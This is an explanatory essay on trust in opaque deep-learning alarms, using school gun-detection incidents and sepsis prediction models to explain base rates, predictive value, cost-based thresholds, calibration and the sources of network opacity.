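# Opacity in deep learning and trust in high-stakes alarm decisions

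## Alarms, errors and opaque networks

In January 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection camera system raised no alarm when a student fired a pistol in a Nashville school cafeteria (Axios, *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*, 2025). That October, the same product flagged a teenager with a bag of crisps in Baltimore County, Maryland, and police arrived with guns drawn (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*).

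An alarm signals that a specified dangerous event is happening or about to happen, and is meant to trigger a response. For most of the history of automatic alarms, somebody could explain that one went off because, for example, smoke had reached a sensor or a patient's blood pressure had dropped below a set threshold. Many newer alarms come from deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers tuned by a training procedure, and only to a small degree on rules that a person wrote. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis, security teams to spot intruders in computer systems and carmakers to anticipate collisions, and there are proposals to use them in missile warning. These networks are opaque, meaning that their users, and often their makers, cannot follow the route from input to output. If nobody can follow that route, what could justify acting on the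 alarm, or ignoring it?

### From sensor to response

The network is only one part of an alarm system. Omnilert's product uses a school's existing security cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) put the number of connected cameras at over 7,000, while the local news outlet The Banner, reporting on an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, gave 9,500. The software searches the camera frames for people and the objects around them. For each candidate object, a network of this kind computes a score that is higher the more the image resembles the guns in its training examples. If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

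The students whom police detained in Baltimore County later sued. They allege in their complaint that the alert had a confidence rating of 90 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has ruled on the allegations. Omnilert's threshold is not public, but its policy suggests a low one. The company told WMAR-2 News, for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, that it considers a missed gun the worst result and therefore sends every object that might be a gun to trained reviewers.

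In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, a report for CNN, Musa quotes Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, as saying that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and sends a person a picture, a short video and the location. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff check the image and forward it to the district's safety staff, who validate or cancel the alert. Police are supposed to be told only about validated alerts. The safety staff cancelled the crisp-bag alert within two minutes, but officers still came because a principal who had missed the cancellation reported the alert separately.

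In some systems, no person reviews the network's output before the system acts on it. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, analysed cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. These cars move from sensing to perception, planning and control, and the network's list of detected objects goes straight to a planning module that steers or brakes. The researchers assume that if perception comes too late, no driver can take over in time.

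An error can enter at any of these stages, and it matters which. Nashville's school district says that the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. The company said this camera later raised alerts on police officers' drawn guns. If Omnilert is right, no frame contained the shooter's weapon, and no network could have found it. If the district is right, the gun may have appeared in a frame but been too small for this network to detect. Either way, the system raised no alarm during a shooting, which is a miss for anyone relying on it.

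### How a deep network computes a score

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the brightness of red, green and blue. A network's basic part, the unit or artificial neuron, takes in some of these numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a fixed offset, and passes on the result. A very common design replaces any negative result with zero:

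activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the offset. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −1, and an offset of −0.3, the unit computes 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 and outputs 0.5, which is its activation. A strong input raises the activation if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

A layer is a set of such units working in parallel. The activations of each layer become the inputs of the next, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. In networks trained on images, units in early layers often respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers to textures and parts of objects. The last layer outputs one number, z, for each category. For a yes-or-no question such as "gun or no gun", the network usually converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). A z of 0 gives a score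 of 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives 0.90.

The weights come from training. Engineers collect examples and label each one "gun" or "no gun". The weights start as random numbers. The training program runs an example through the network and measures how far the score is from the label. A common measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the score the network gave the correct answer, so a photograph of a gun that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times over all the training examples. When the loss stops falling on examples held out of training, the engineers freeze the weights and release the network.

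Makers of gun detectors often describe their training images. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the software of ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, trained on images of more than 100 types of firearm. Omnilert said in a statement, reprinted in Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025), that it prefers fewer images with careful hand annotation to millions of gun pictures. Better labels probably help, but a description of the training set doesn't show how often a detector makes mistakes. Labels also give the network only the correct answers and don't determine which patterns in the pixels it uses to reach them. If most people with guns in the training images hold an arm in a certain way, the position of the arm will raise the score too.

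Anyone with access to a deep network can print out every weight and activation, but these numbers are not reasons that a person could check. Pavlitska and colleagues list this lack of explainability among five limitations of deep networks. Another is a lack of plausibility, meaning that a network can assign high confidence to things that cannot exist, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. Only a comparison with real outcomes can therefore show whether a score of 0.9 should be read as a 90 per cent chance.

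### Counting the errors

Every case an alarm system examines has one of four outcomes. If the event is dangerous, the system either raises a correct alarm or raises none, which is a miss. If the case is harmless, the system either raises a false alarm or correctly stays silent. For example, a hypothetical detector might examine 1,000 people, ten of whom carry a visible gun.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
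|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 9 correct alarms | 1 miss | 10 |
| No gun | 99 false alarms | 891 correct silences | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 9 out of 10, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-events that raise no alarm, here 891 out of 990, or 90 per cent. The base rate is how often the event occurs among the cases examined, here 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent.

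The person who receives an alarm needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, or the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is 9 out of 108, about 8 per cent. The detector classifies nine in ten armed people and nine in ten unarmed people correctly, but eleven of every twelve alarms are false because unarmed people far outnumber armed ones. If 100 of the 1,000 people carried guns, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 50 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this problem. The detector in the table is 90 per cent accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate.

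Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. Lowering it may let the detector catch the tenth gun but cause, say, another 200 false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event case. The ten armed and 990 unarmed people form 9,900 pairs, and if the armed person has the higher score in 9,405 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Developers like the AUROC because it sums up a network in one number, but it does not reflect the base rate, so a network with an excellent AUROC can still produce alarms that are nearly all false.

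Baltimore City (a separate school district from Baltimore County) uses walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv, in 27 schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reported that roughly 30 per cent of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all of them for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year, and in the following one they had found a BB gun. The positive predictive value was therefore practically zero. The scanners' sensitivity is unknown because nobody records the weapons they miss. The same figures could mean that the schools had no weapons in them or that the scanners failed to detect them.

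The Banner, citing the inspector general's findings, reported that staff in Baltimore County had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, treats this as a finding that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false. That may be nearly right, but an alert can correctly detect a gun and still require no call, as with the alerts on police officers' drawn pistols in Nashville after the shooting. Anyone counting false alarms must first decide whether the event to be detected is a visible gun or a person threatening others with one.

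The same record casts some doubt on the 90 per cent rating in the complaint. A well-calibrated detector's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about nine in ten of the alerts it rates at 90 per cent show a real gun. So few alerts needed the police that it is hard to believe Omnilert's ratings are well calibrated, although the published share covers alerts of every rating, not only high ones.

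### Reliability, trust and explanation

Debates about opaque networks often fail to distinguish between reliability, trust and explanation. Reliability depends on how often a system errs in a particular setting. Someone has to establish it by counting errors, and it can change when the cameras, the building or the people change. Trust is a state of mind in the people who receive the alarms. It is warranted when their reliance on the system matches the evidence for its reliability, but it can easily exceed or fall short of that evidence. An explanation is a claim about what produced one verdict, and it can be false.

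After the crisp-bag alert, the district's superintendent said that the program had done what it was supposed to do, and Omnilert said that it had operated as designed. Both statements may well be true of a product designed to flag anything gun-like and leave the rest to people, but neither includes an error rate. According to Jacobs, ZeroEyes, whose product operates in 43 American states, has released little public data on its accuracy or false alarms. The districts that pay for it presumably trust it for reasons other than published figures.

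Trying a system out on a few cases also gives only limited grounds for trusting it. Anna Goldenberg, a scientist who was building a network to predict cardiac arrests, described how doctors come to terms with such tools in Undark's 2019 article *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. They "throw some cases against the system" and see whether they trust it. But a system that gets one case in ten wrong still has a 12 per cent chance of getting twenty trial cases right in a row.

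Explanations can also mislead by sounding reasonable before anyone has tested them. A company spokesperson blamed the Baltimore County alert on lighting and other problems with the image, which made the student's bag look like a gun. The inspector general's report denied that the bag was the trigger and pointed to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, and to an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. These accounts cannot both be complete. To choose between them, someone would have to alter the image, by removing the glare or straightening the hand, and see whether the score fell. Even the correct explanation would not show how many other students the system will flag or how many guns it will miss.

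Researchers disagree about how much an explanation is worth. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, argued in the Undark article that medicine is already full of black boxes and that the concern should be the rate of false positives and false negatives over time. In his view, doctors can use a program without understanding it if those rates are good enough. A group of physicians and researchers quoted in the same article asked why patients should trust a treatment if their doctors do not understand why an algorithm made the diagnosis that led to it. Pavlitska and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that a lack of explainability is not directly hazardous but limits how well engineers can validate a system, so failure modes can stay hidden even while the system is in use.

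Kohane's position looks strong wherever errors can be counted. At the time of the Undark article, Massachusetts General Hospital was running 50,000 screening mammograms a year through a network that helps detect dense breast tissue, and its radiologists could compare the output with their own readings as often as they liked. A school district can learn about false alarms from thousands of alerts, but it may never see enough real guns to learn what share its system would miss.

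## How base rates and error costs set the alarm threshold

A school district that knew exactly how often its detector missed guns and how often it flagged harmless objects would still have to choose a threshold. To do so, someone must decide how many false alarms catching one gun is worth, which is a judgement about costs that no fact about the network can settle. The threshold can then be calculated with simple algebra.

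### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the event is real, given everything the detector has measured about one case. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss, or how much worse the outcome is when a real event raises no alarm than when it raises one. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm, or how much worse the outcome is when a harmless case raises an alarm than when it raises none.

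Silence is an error only if the event is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. An alarm is an error only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_miss + C_false) > C_false, so the system should raise an alarm when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Dividing top and bottom by C_false turns the threshold into 1/(1 + R), where R is the cost ratio, C_miss/C_false. To set the threshold, people only have to decide how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, without putting a price on a life or a lockdown. If the answer is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Of the cases exactly at that threshold, 20 out of 21 are harmless, but raising an alarm is still no worse than staying silent. The threshold is 50 per cent if the costs are equal and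 about 0.1 per cent if the cost ratio is 1,000.

Medical statisticians express the same rule in terms of gains. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a doctor weighs the profit P from treating a patient who has a disease against the loss L from treating one who does not, and treats when the probability of disease exceeds L/(L + P). P corresponds to C_miss, since a doctor who fails to treat a sick patient forgoes that profit.

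### Where the base rate comes in

The base rate does not appear in the threshold because it is already part of p. Bayes' rule separates the two. The odds of an event after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is real than if the case is harmless. With a base rate of b, the odds beforehand are b/(1 − b), and the rule becomes: raise an alarm when

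likelihood ratio > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b

With a cost ratio of 20, the alarm threshold is a 4.8 per cent probability of a real event, whatever the base rate. If the base rate is 1 per cent, reaching that threshold requires evidence about five times as probable under a real event as under no event (99/20). If the base rate is one in a million, the evidence has to be about 50,000 times as probable, which makes it ten thousand times stronger than in the first case. A missile-warning system needs even stronger evidence because the event it detects is rarer still.

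A test set with a larger share of events than occurs in practice can therefore make alarms look far more reliable than they will be in use. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, tested a deep network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs in response to infection. Among 432 patients with sepsis and 432 without, 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. The researchers then kept all the patients without sepsis but only 34 of those with it, to match the 7.2 per cent rate in their full data, and the positive predictive value fell to 70 per cent. The specificity stayed at 96.75 per cent because the network raised the same 14 or so false alarms, but the number of correct alarms fell from 381 to 33. At a base rate of 3.3 per cent, only about half of its alarms would be correct.

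### Why the score has to be calibrated

The rule compares a probability with a threshold, but a network's score may be nothing like a probability. Kim, Tae and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of Deep-Learning-Based Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Prediction System*, built a deep network that scores intensive-care patients for septic shock, in which blood pressure collapses. When they set the cut-off at 95 out of 100, only 5.4 per cent of the alarms were correct, which they attributed to the rarity of the event. A doctor who read the 95 as a probability would expect nearly every alarm to be real. At a cost ratio of 20, the threshold is a probability of about 4.8 per cent, so these alarms are just worth raising on average, and a cut-off of 95 on the network's scale is roughly equivalent to 4.8 on a calibrated one.

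It is also easy to err in the other direction. Suppose a hospital applies the 4.8 per cent threshold to a network that outputs 5 per cent when the real frequency is 1 per cent. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 20, raising an alarm for such a patient has an expected loss of 0.99, compared with 0.20 for not raising one.

Some of this distortion comes from training. When events are rare, a network can keep its loss low by giving every case a low score, so engineers often make each event count for more. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) used weights based on how rare sepsis was in the training data. Suppose one training case in 100 is an event and the loss counts it 99 times. Events and non-events then carry equal weight, and the loss is lowest if the network gives a score of 0.5 to a case whose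 real probability is 1 per cent. Engineers who know the weight can undo its effect by converting the score to odds and dividing by 99.

A more general repair is to fit a second function that converts scores to observed frequencies. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* fitted an S-shaped curve to its best model's scores before assessing any thresholds for action. This does not change the order of the cases, so it does not change the AUROC. An AUROC alone is therefore no evidence that the event occurs in 5 per cent of cases scored at 5 per cent. The repair lasts only as long as the base rate and the patients stay similar to those in the data used to fit the curve.

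### A sepsis model at three hospitals

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) contains enough counts to apply the rule to a widely used alarm. The researchers studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into Epic's electronic patient records and computes a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. The study covered three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston from August to October 2024. The model ran in the background, so staff could not see its scores or react to them. The researchers counted a score of 25 or more as an alarm, as Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

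This model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, rather than a deep network. The arithmetic below applies to any detector, interpretable or not, because it uses only the numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts.

Of 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 involved sepsis. With a sensitivity of 62 per cent, the system correctly flagged about 650 of these and missed about 399. With a specificity of 87.6 per cent, it raised about 3,830 false alarms among the other 30,902. About 14.5 per cent of the alarms were therefore correct, or roughly one correct alarm for every six false ones.

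Whether that is good enough depends on how much a missed case costs relative to a false alarm. A hospital could ignore the model and either never raise an alarm or treat every patient as a suspected case. The table gives the total cost of each policy, counting one false alarm as 1.

| Cost ratio | Alarm at a score of 25 | Never alarm | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,825 | 5,245 | 30,902 |
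| 20 | 11,810 | 20,980 | 30,902 |
| 100 | 43,730 | 104,900 | 30,902 |

At a threshold of 25, the model is better than never alarming if the 650 misses it prevents outweigh its 3,830 false alarms, which requires a miss to be more than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm (3,830/650). It is better than always alarming if the 27,072 false alarms it avoids outweigh its 399 misses, which requires a miss to be less than about 68 times as bad as a false alarm (27,072/399). Outside that range, a hospital would do better without the model at this threshold. Even within the range, another threshold might be better than 25.

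The calculation assumes that every miss costs the same, that every false alarm costs the same however many came before it, and that a correct alarm avoids the whole cost of a miss. The last assumption is the weakest. Half of the 650 correct alarms came within two hours of the onset of sepsis, and a quarter came within 45 minutes. The study also dates onset by orders for cultures and antibiotics as well as by the patient's deterioration, so doctors had already acted on a suspected infection by the time it counts a case as sepsis. The hospital may therefore have caught cases that the model missed, and the true cost ratio may be lower than the danger of sepsis suggests. But Tuttle and colleagues report that the score exceeded 25 at the time of the event in the 399 remaining cases, so in some of these the alarm may have come late rather than never.

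Some evaluations score alarms on their timing. Do and colleagues describe a 2019 sepsis prediction competition that rewarded early detection and deducted points for alarms that were false, late or far too early.

The pooled figures also hide a large difference between age groups. Among patients over 69, 7 per cent had sepsis, and the specificity at the same score of 25 was only 67.8 per cent. Repeating the calculation for this group shows that the threshold is useful for cost ratios of about 6 to 27. A hospital with a cost ratio of 50 would therefore do better to raise the alarm for every patient over 69, even though the pooled figures support keeping the model's threshold. A single threshold is right for all groups only if a given score corresponds to the same probability of sepsis in each.

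### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin introduced a compact way to make such comparisons in 2006, under the name of decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives their measure, the net benefit, as

net benefit = sensitivity × b − (1 − specificity) × (1 − b) × w

where b is again the base rate and w is the odds at the threshold probability, which equals 1 divided by the cost ratio. The first product is the share of all cases that are correct alarms. The formula subtracts the share that are false alarms, after shrinking it by the cost ratio. For the Tufts hospitals and a cost ratio of 20, this gives 0.0203 − 0.1199/20, or about 0.014. The model is then worth as much as one that caught 14 sepsis cases in every 1,000 hospitalisations and raised no false alarms. Never alarming has a net benefit of zero, and always alarming has one of about −0.016.

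*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea of net benefit to a formula of Peirce's that assigns a profit to each true positive and a loss to each false one. The same article points out that these profits and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, their ratio is typically subjective and varies from one clinician or patient to the next. Analysts therefore plot net benefit over a range of thresholds to see where a model beats the alternatives. Choosing the range still requires judgement. In the tonsillectomy study, the researchers used thresholds of 5 to 20 per cent, equivalent to cost ratios from 19 down to 4, because these lay above the usual rate of bleeding but below the point at which it would be unreasonable not to act.

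Net benefit can settle comparisons that AUROC and calibration leave open. *Decision curve analysis*, an article on confidence intervals for the measure, gives the example of two models that predict prostate cancer. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor couldn't choose between the models from those facts alone. Net benefit counts the correct and false alarms each model would produce at the doctor's chosen threshold, so it measures the effects of a lower AUROC and of miscalibration in the same unit.

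### One patient, many predictions

The Tufts figures so far are based on one result per hospitalisation. But a nurse receives alarms one at a time, and the model makes about a hundred predictions per patient per day. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also evaluated it hour by hour. Each hour, starting with the second after admission, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The average positive predictive value fell from 14.5 to 4 per cent, which raised the number of false alarms per correct one from six to 24.

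They attribute the gap partly to false alarms that the count per hospitalisation leaves out, because for patients who developed sepsis it covers only the eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of under five hours compared with almost seven days, which gave the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

If the cost ratio stays at 20, a rate of 24 false alarms per correct one reverses the earlier verdict, because the average alarm now does more harm than good. But the ratio has to change with the unit being counted. Five false alarms about one patient in an afternoon probably do less harm than five about different patients, and a second correct alarm about the same patient may add no benefit. A hospital that uses the stricter count needs to estimate the harm of one more interruption rather than reuse a cost ratio it chose for whole hospitalisations.

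Many hospitals let staff mute an alarm for a time. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alarm, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance. They think early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced useful later ones.

The size of the gap varies by site. A validation across four hospital systems, which Tuttle and colleagues cite, found a smaller one. Do and colleagues applied a deep network trained on American patients to 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin and got an AUROC of 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction, and a similar result when they counted only each patient's peak score. They warn that peak scores can mislead because a longer stay produces a higher maximum by chance alone, so the result depends on whether patients with and without sepsis stayed for similar lengths of time.

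### Millions of frames a day

The same problem is much larger with cameras. If each of the 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County passes one frame a second to the gun detector, the software checks 821 million frames a day. Even if it wrongly flags only one harmless frame in 100 million, a specificity of 99.999999 per cent, it raises about eight false alarms a day, or 3,000 a year. If a real gun appeared on camera once a year, the alarms would be worth raising only if one miss were worse than 3,000 false alarms.

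One frame a second is a cautious assumption. Omnilert says in a press release that its detector handles between 1 and 30. But more frames would not increase incidents proportionally, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a bag that looks like a gun in one will probably look like a gun in the next.

The real numbers seem to be of a similar size. Lon Engel, the lawyer for the students suing over the crisp-bag incident, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. That figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but it would come to nearly 9,000 in two years, which fits the inspector general's "thousands" of alerts. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged. If Engel's 12 are the remaining 4 per cent, the software flags about 300 objects a day.

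### A threshold for each action

Most of the 300 false alarms a day require only a glance from a reviewer, but that number would be intolerable if each one brought armed police. According to Matthews, the county set aside $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring, or about $5 per flagged object at 300 a day. C_false depends on the action that an alarm triggers, so a system with several possible actions needs several thresholds.

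If a reviewer's glance at a picture counts as 1 unit of harm, an armed response to a harmless student as 500 and a missed gun as 10,000, the probability threshold for showing the picture to a reviewer is 1/10,001, or 0.01 per cent. The threshold for sending the police is 500/10,500, or 4.8 per cent. The lower threshold holds only if reviewers recognise every real gun. If they recognise only half, a review prevents half as much harm on average, so the threshold for review doubles.

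Gupta and colleagues built such stages into their sepsis network. It issues a warning whenever its score passes 0.5 and an alert when three warnings fall within five hours. They recommend that doctors watch the patient closely and perhaps order tests after a warning, and start treatment after an alert. A false alert can therefore lead to unnecessary antibiotics. On the test set, in which half the patients had sepsis, warnings had a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent, while alerts had a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent. The greater certainty of alerts came with less notice, a median of four hours before onset compared with six for the first warning.

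Staging reduces the harm from false alarms only if the later stages stop them. Jacobs reports that analysts at the detection company ZeroEyes were supposed to confirm each alarm before anybody at a Florida middle school acted on it, but the school still went into lockdown over a student's clarinet. In Baltimore County, the review worked, but the principal's separate report bypassed it. Omnilert advertises in a press release that its product can dispatch police, lock doors and sound alarms within two seconds of verification. That speed is valuable in a shooting, but it leaves almost no time to cancel a mistake.

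### Who bears the cost

The formula takes C_miss and C_false as given, but the people who choose a threshold rarely bear both costs. Omnilert's view of a missed gun as the worst result amounts to setting C_miss very high relative to C_false. Engel told WMAR-2 News that his clients have flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety, and he doubts that the communication failures would have happened if the students had been white. The inspector general found no bias in the software's flagging. Even if that is correct, an armed response may be more dangerous for some students than for others, and using an average for C_false would hide this difference.

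Omnilert also faces a lawsuit because its system did not detect the gun in the Nashville shooting. Antonyous Henin, who was injured in the shooting, sued in May 2026, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He alleges that the company afterwards removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. A lower threshold might have helped Henin, if a camera captured the gun, and a higher one might have spared the students in Baltimore County.

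Some complaints concern both missed weapons and false alarms. A Baltimore City councilman cited a settlement over Evolv's scanners. According to CBS News, the Federal Trade Commission alleged in that settlement that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Changing the alarm threshold could not have fixed both problems.

The Baltimore County students want damages and a court order stopping the district from using Omnilert until the district has better verification procedures and training. They are not asking for a different threshold either. Their remedy could make each false alarm less harmful without reducing the number of false alarms. Under the formula, that would strengthen the case for a low threshold.

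## Why a deep network's reasoning is hard to inspect

A company can remove some kinds of opacity by opening its files, but not all. If the Baltimore County lawsuit goes to trial, a court could order Omnilert to hand over its threshold, its training images and every weight in its network. The students would then know how high a score had to be to raise an alarm, but they would probably still not know why a hand and a bag of crisps reached that score.

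### What disclosure can cure

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: secrecy, a lack of expertise, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Omnilert's unpublished threshold is an example of secrecy, which disclosure would remove. A school principal who received the network's weights would also need an expert to analyze them. But the nature and scale of the method would still make the network's reasoning hard for the expert to follow, and further disclosure would not help.

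Pavlitska and colleagues make a similar distinction for self-driving cars. They think a network may be hard to explain because its makers documented it badly or lack the right tools, and better engineering can often fix those problems. They think it may also be hard to explain because networks are statistical and non-causal by nature, which is harder to fix. They add that an attacker could exploit the lack of traceability to cause errors that nobody notices.

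*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, by the philosopher Humphreys (2009), defines opacity more exactly, with simulations in mind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, the steps that bear on whether to believe the result). It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Opacity in this sense depends on the person, so the threshold is opaque to the students but not to Omnilert. The network's arithmetic is essentially opaque to everyone. If a network performs a billion multiplications per image, a person checking one a second would need almost 32 years.

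Even a complete check might not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would know how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it. A printout of a network's activations is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Size and training order

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of a network make it opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts cannot tell by inspection why, in general, an input leads to an output, and training-opaque if they cannot tell how the training data led to the weights. Doctors can give either kind of explanation for a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the scan or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

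To test a property, he adds it to a small model that people can read, such as a decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), and considers whether the model becomes opaque.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values that vary smoothly | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: effects that do not simply add up | No | No |
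| Instrumentality: internal quantities without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: weights that depend on the order of the training data | No | Yes |

A small decision tree is already nonlinear, and it stays readable even when one of its rules uses a continuous quantity such as height or a compound one such as mass (volume times density). With millions of rules, the tree becomes too large for anyone to hold in mind.

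The argument about size is less secure for single verdicts. In a balanced tree with a million endpoints, each case passes through only 20 yes-or-no questions, and a person can check 20 answers. This doesn't refute Søgaard, who defines inference-opacity in terms of what a model does in general. But someone deciding whether to act on an alarm needs the reasons for that alarm. A network usually has no short path to check, because a large part of its weights can contribute to every score, so the way the computation is spread out matters as well as its size.

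Training-opacity can affect even a network with two weights. Each weight reflects thousands or millions of examples, and its final value can depend on the order of those examples. Two networks that start from the same weights and train on the same data in a different order respond to different examples along the way. There may therefore be no stable answer to which photographs taught a detector to flag a bag. A company that had kept the full training history could replay it, so disclosure would help. But adjusting a million weights a million times makes a trillion small changes, which someone would still have to summarise.

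### Features spread across units

A deep network would be much easier to inspect if each unit stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each unit responds to only one feature, or property of the input, such as the colour red, left-facing curves or dog snouts. Some units in real image networks match a single feature, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In large language models, units that match one feature seem to be rare.

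One reason is that a network can represent a feature as a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across several units. Researchers call this a distributed representation, and nobody can read it one unit at a time. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative. Feature A produces the activations (0.6, 0.8) and feature B produces (0.8, −0.6). An inspector who looks only at the first unit finds that it responds to both features and can't tell which is present. The representation loses no information, though. The next layer can detect A by multiplying the activations by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 if only A is present and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 if only B is present.

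These two directions are at right angles, and two units allow only two such directions. A network can store more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that features A, B and C have to share two units. The most even arrangement is three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

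A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two arrows is the sum of the products of their coordinates. For each pair it is −0.5, so a fully active feature lowers the read-out of each of the others by 0.5. The toy network adds up the arrows of the active features, measures the overlap of the total with each arrow, and replaces negative results with zero:

read-out = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

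Here x lists the strengths of the features, W is a table whose columns are the arrows, Wᵀ is that table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is an offset, which is zero in this example.

| Active features | A, B, C before zeroing | A, B, C after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, with B at half strength | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
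| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The read-out is perfect when one feature is active, but when two equally strong features are active, each appears at half its real strength. If A is an umbrella in full view and B is a half-hidden pistol, the pistol does not appear in the read-out at all.

If all three are active, the arrows cancel, and both units have an activation of zero, as they do when nothing is present. Even a skilled and patient inspector could not distinguish these cases using only the two activations. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, notes that most philosophical accounts attribute opacity to the limits of the people who inspect a system, and argues that some opacity has other origins. Cancelled arrows seem to be a small example, although an inspector could still distinguish the cases using an earlier layer.

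A network can tolerate such errors if its features are rare. If each of the three features occurs independently in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.7 per cent of inputs. That rises to 50 per cent if each feature occurs in half of all inputs.

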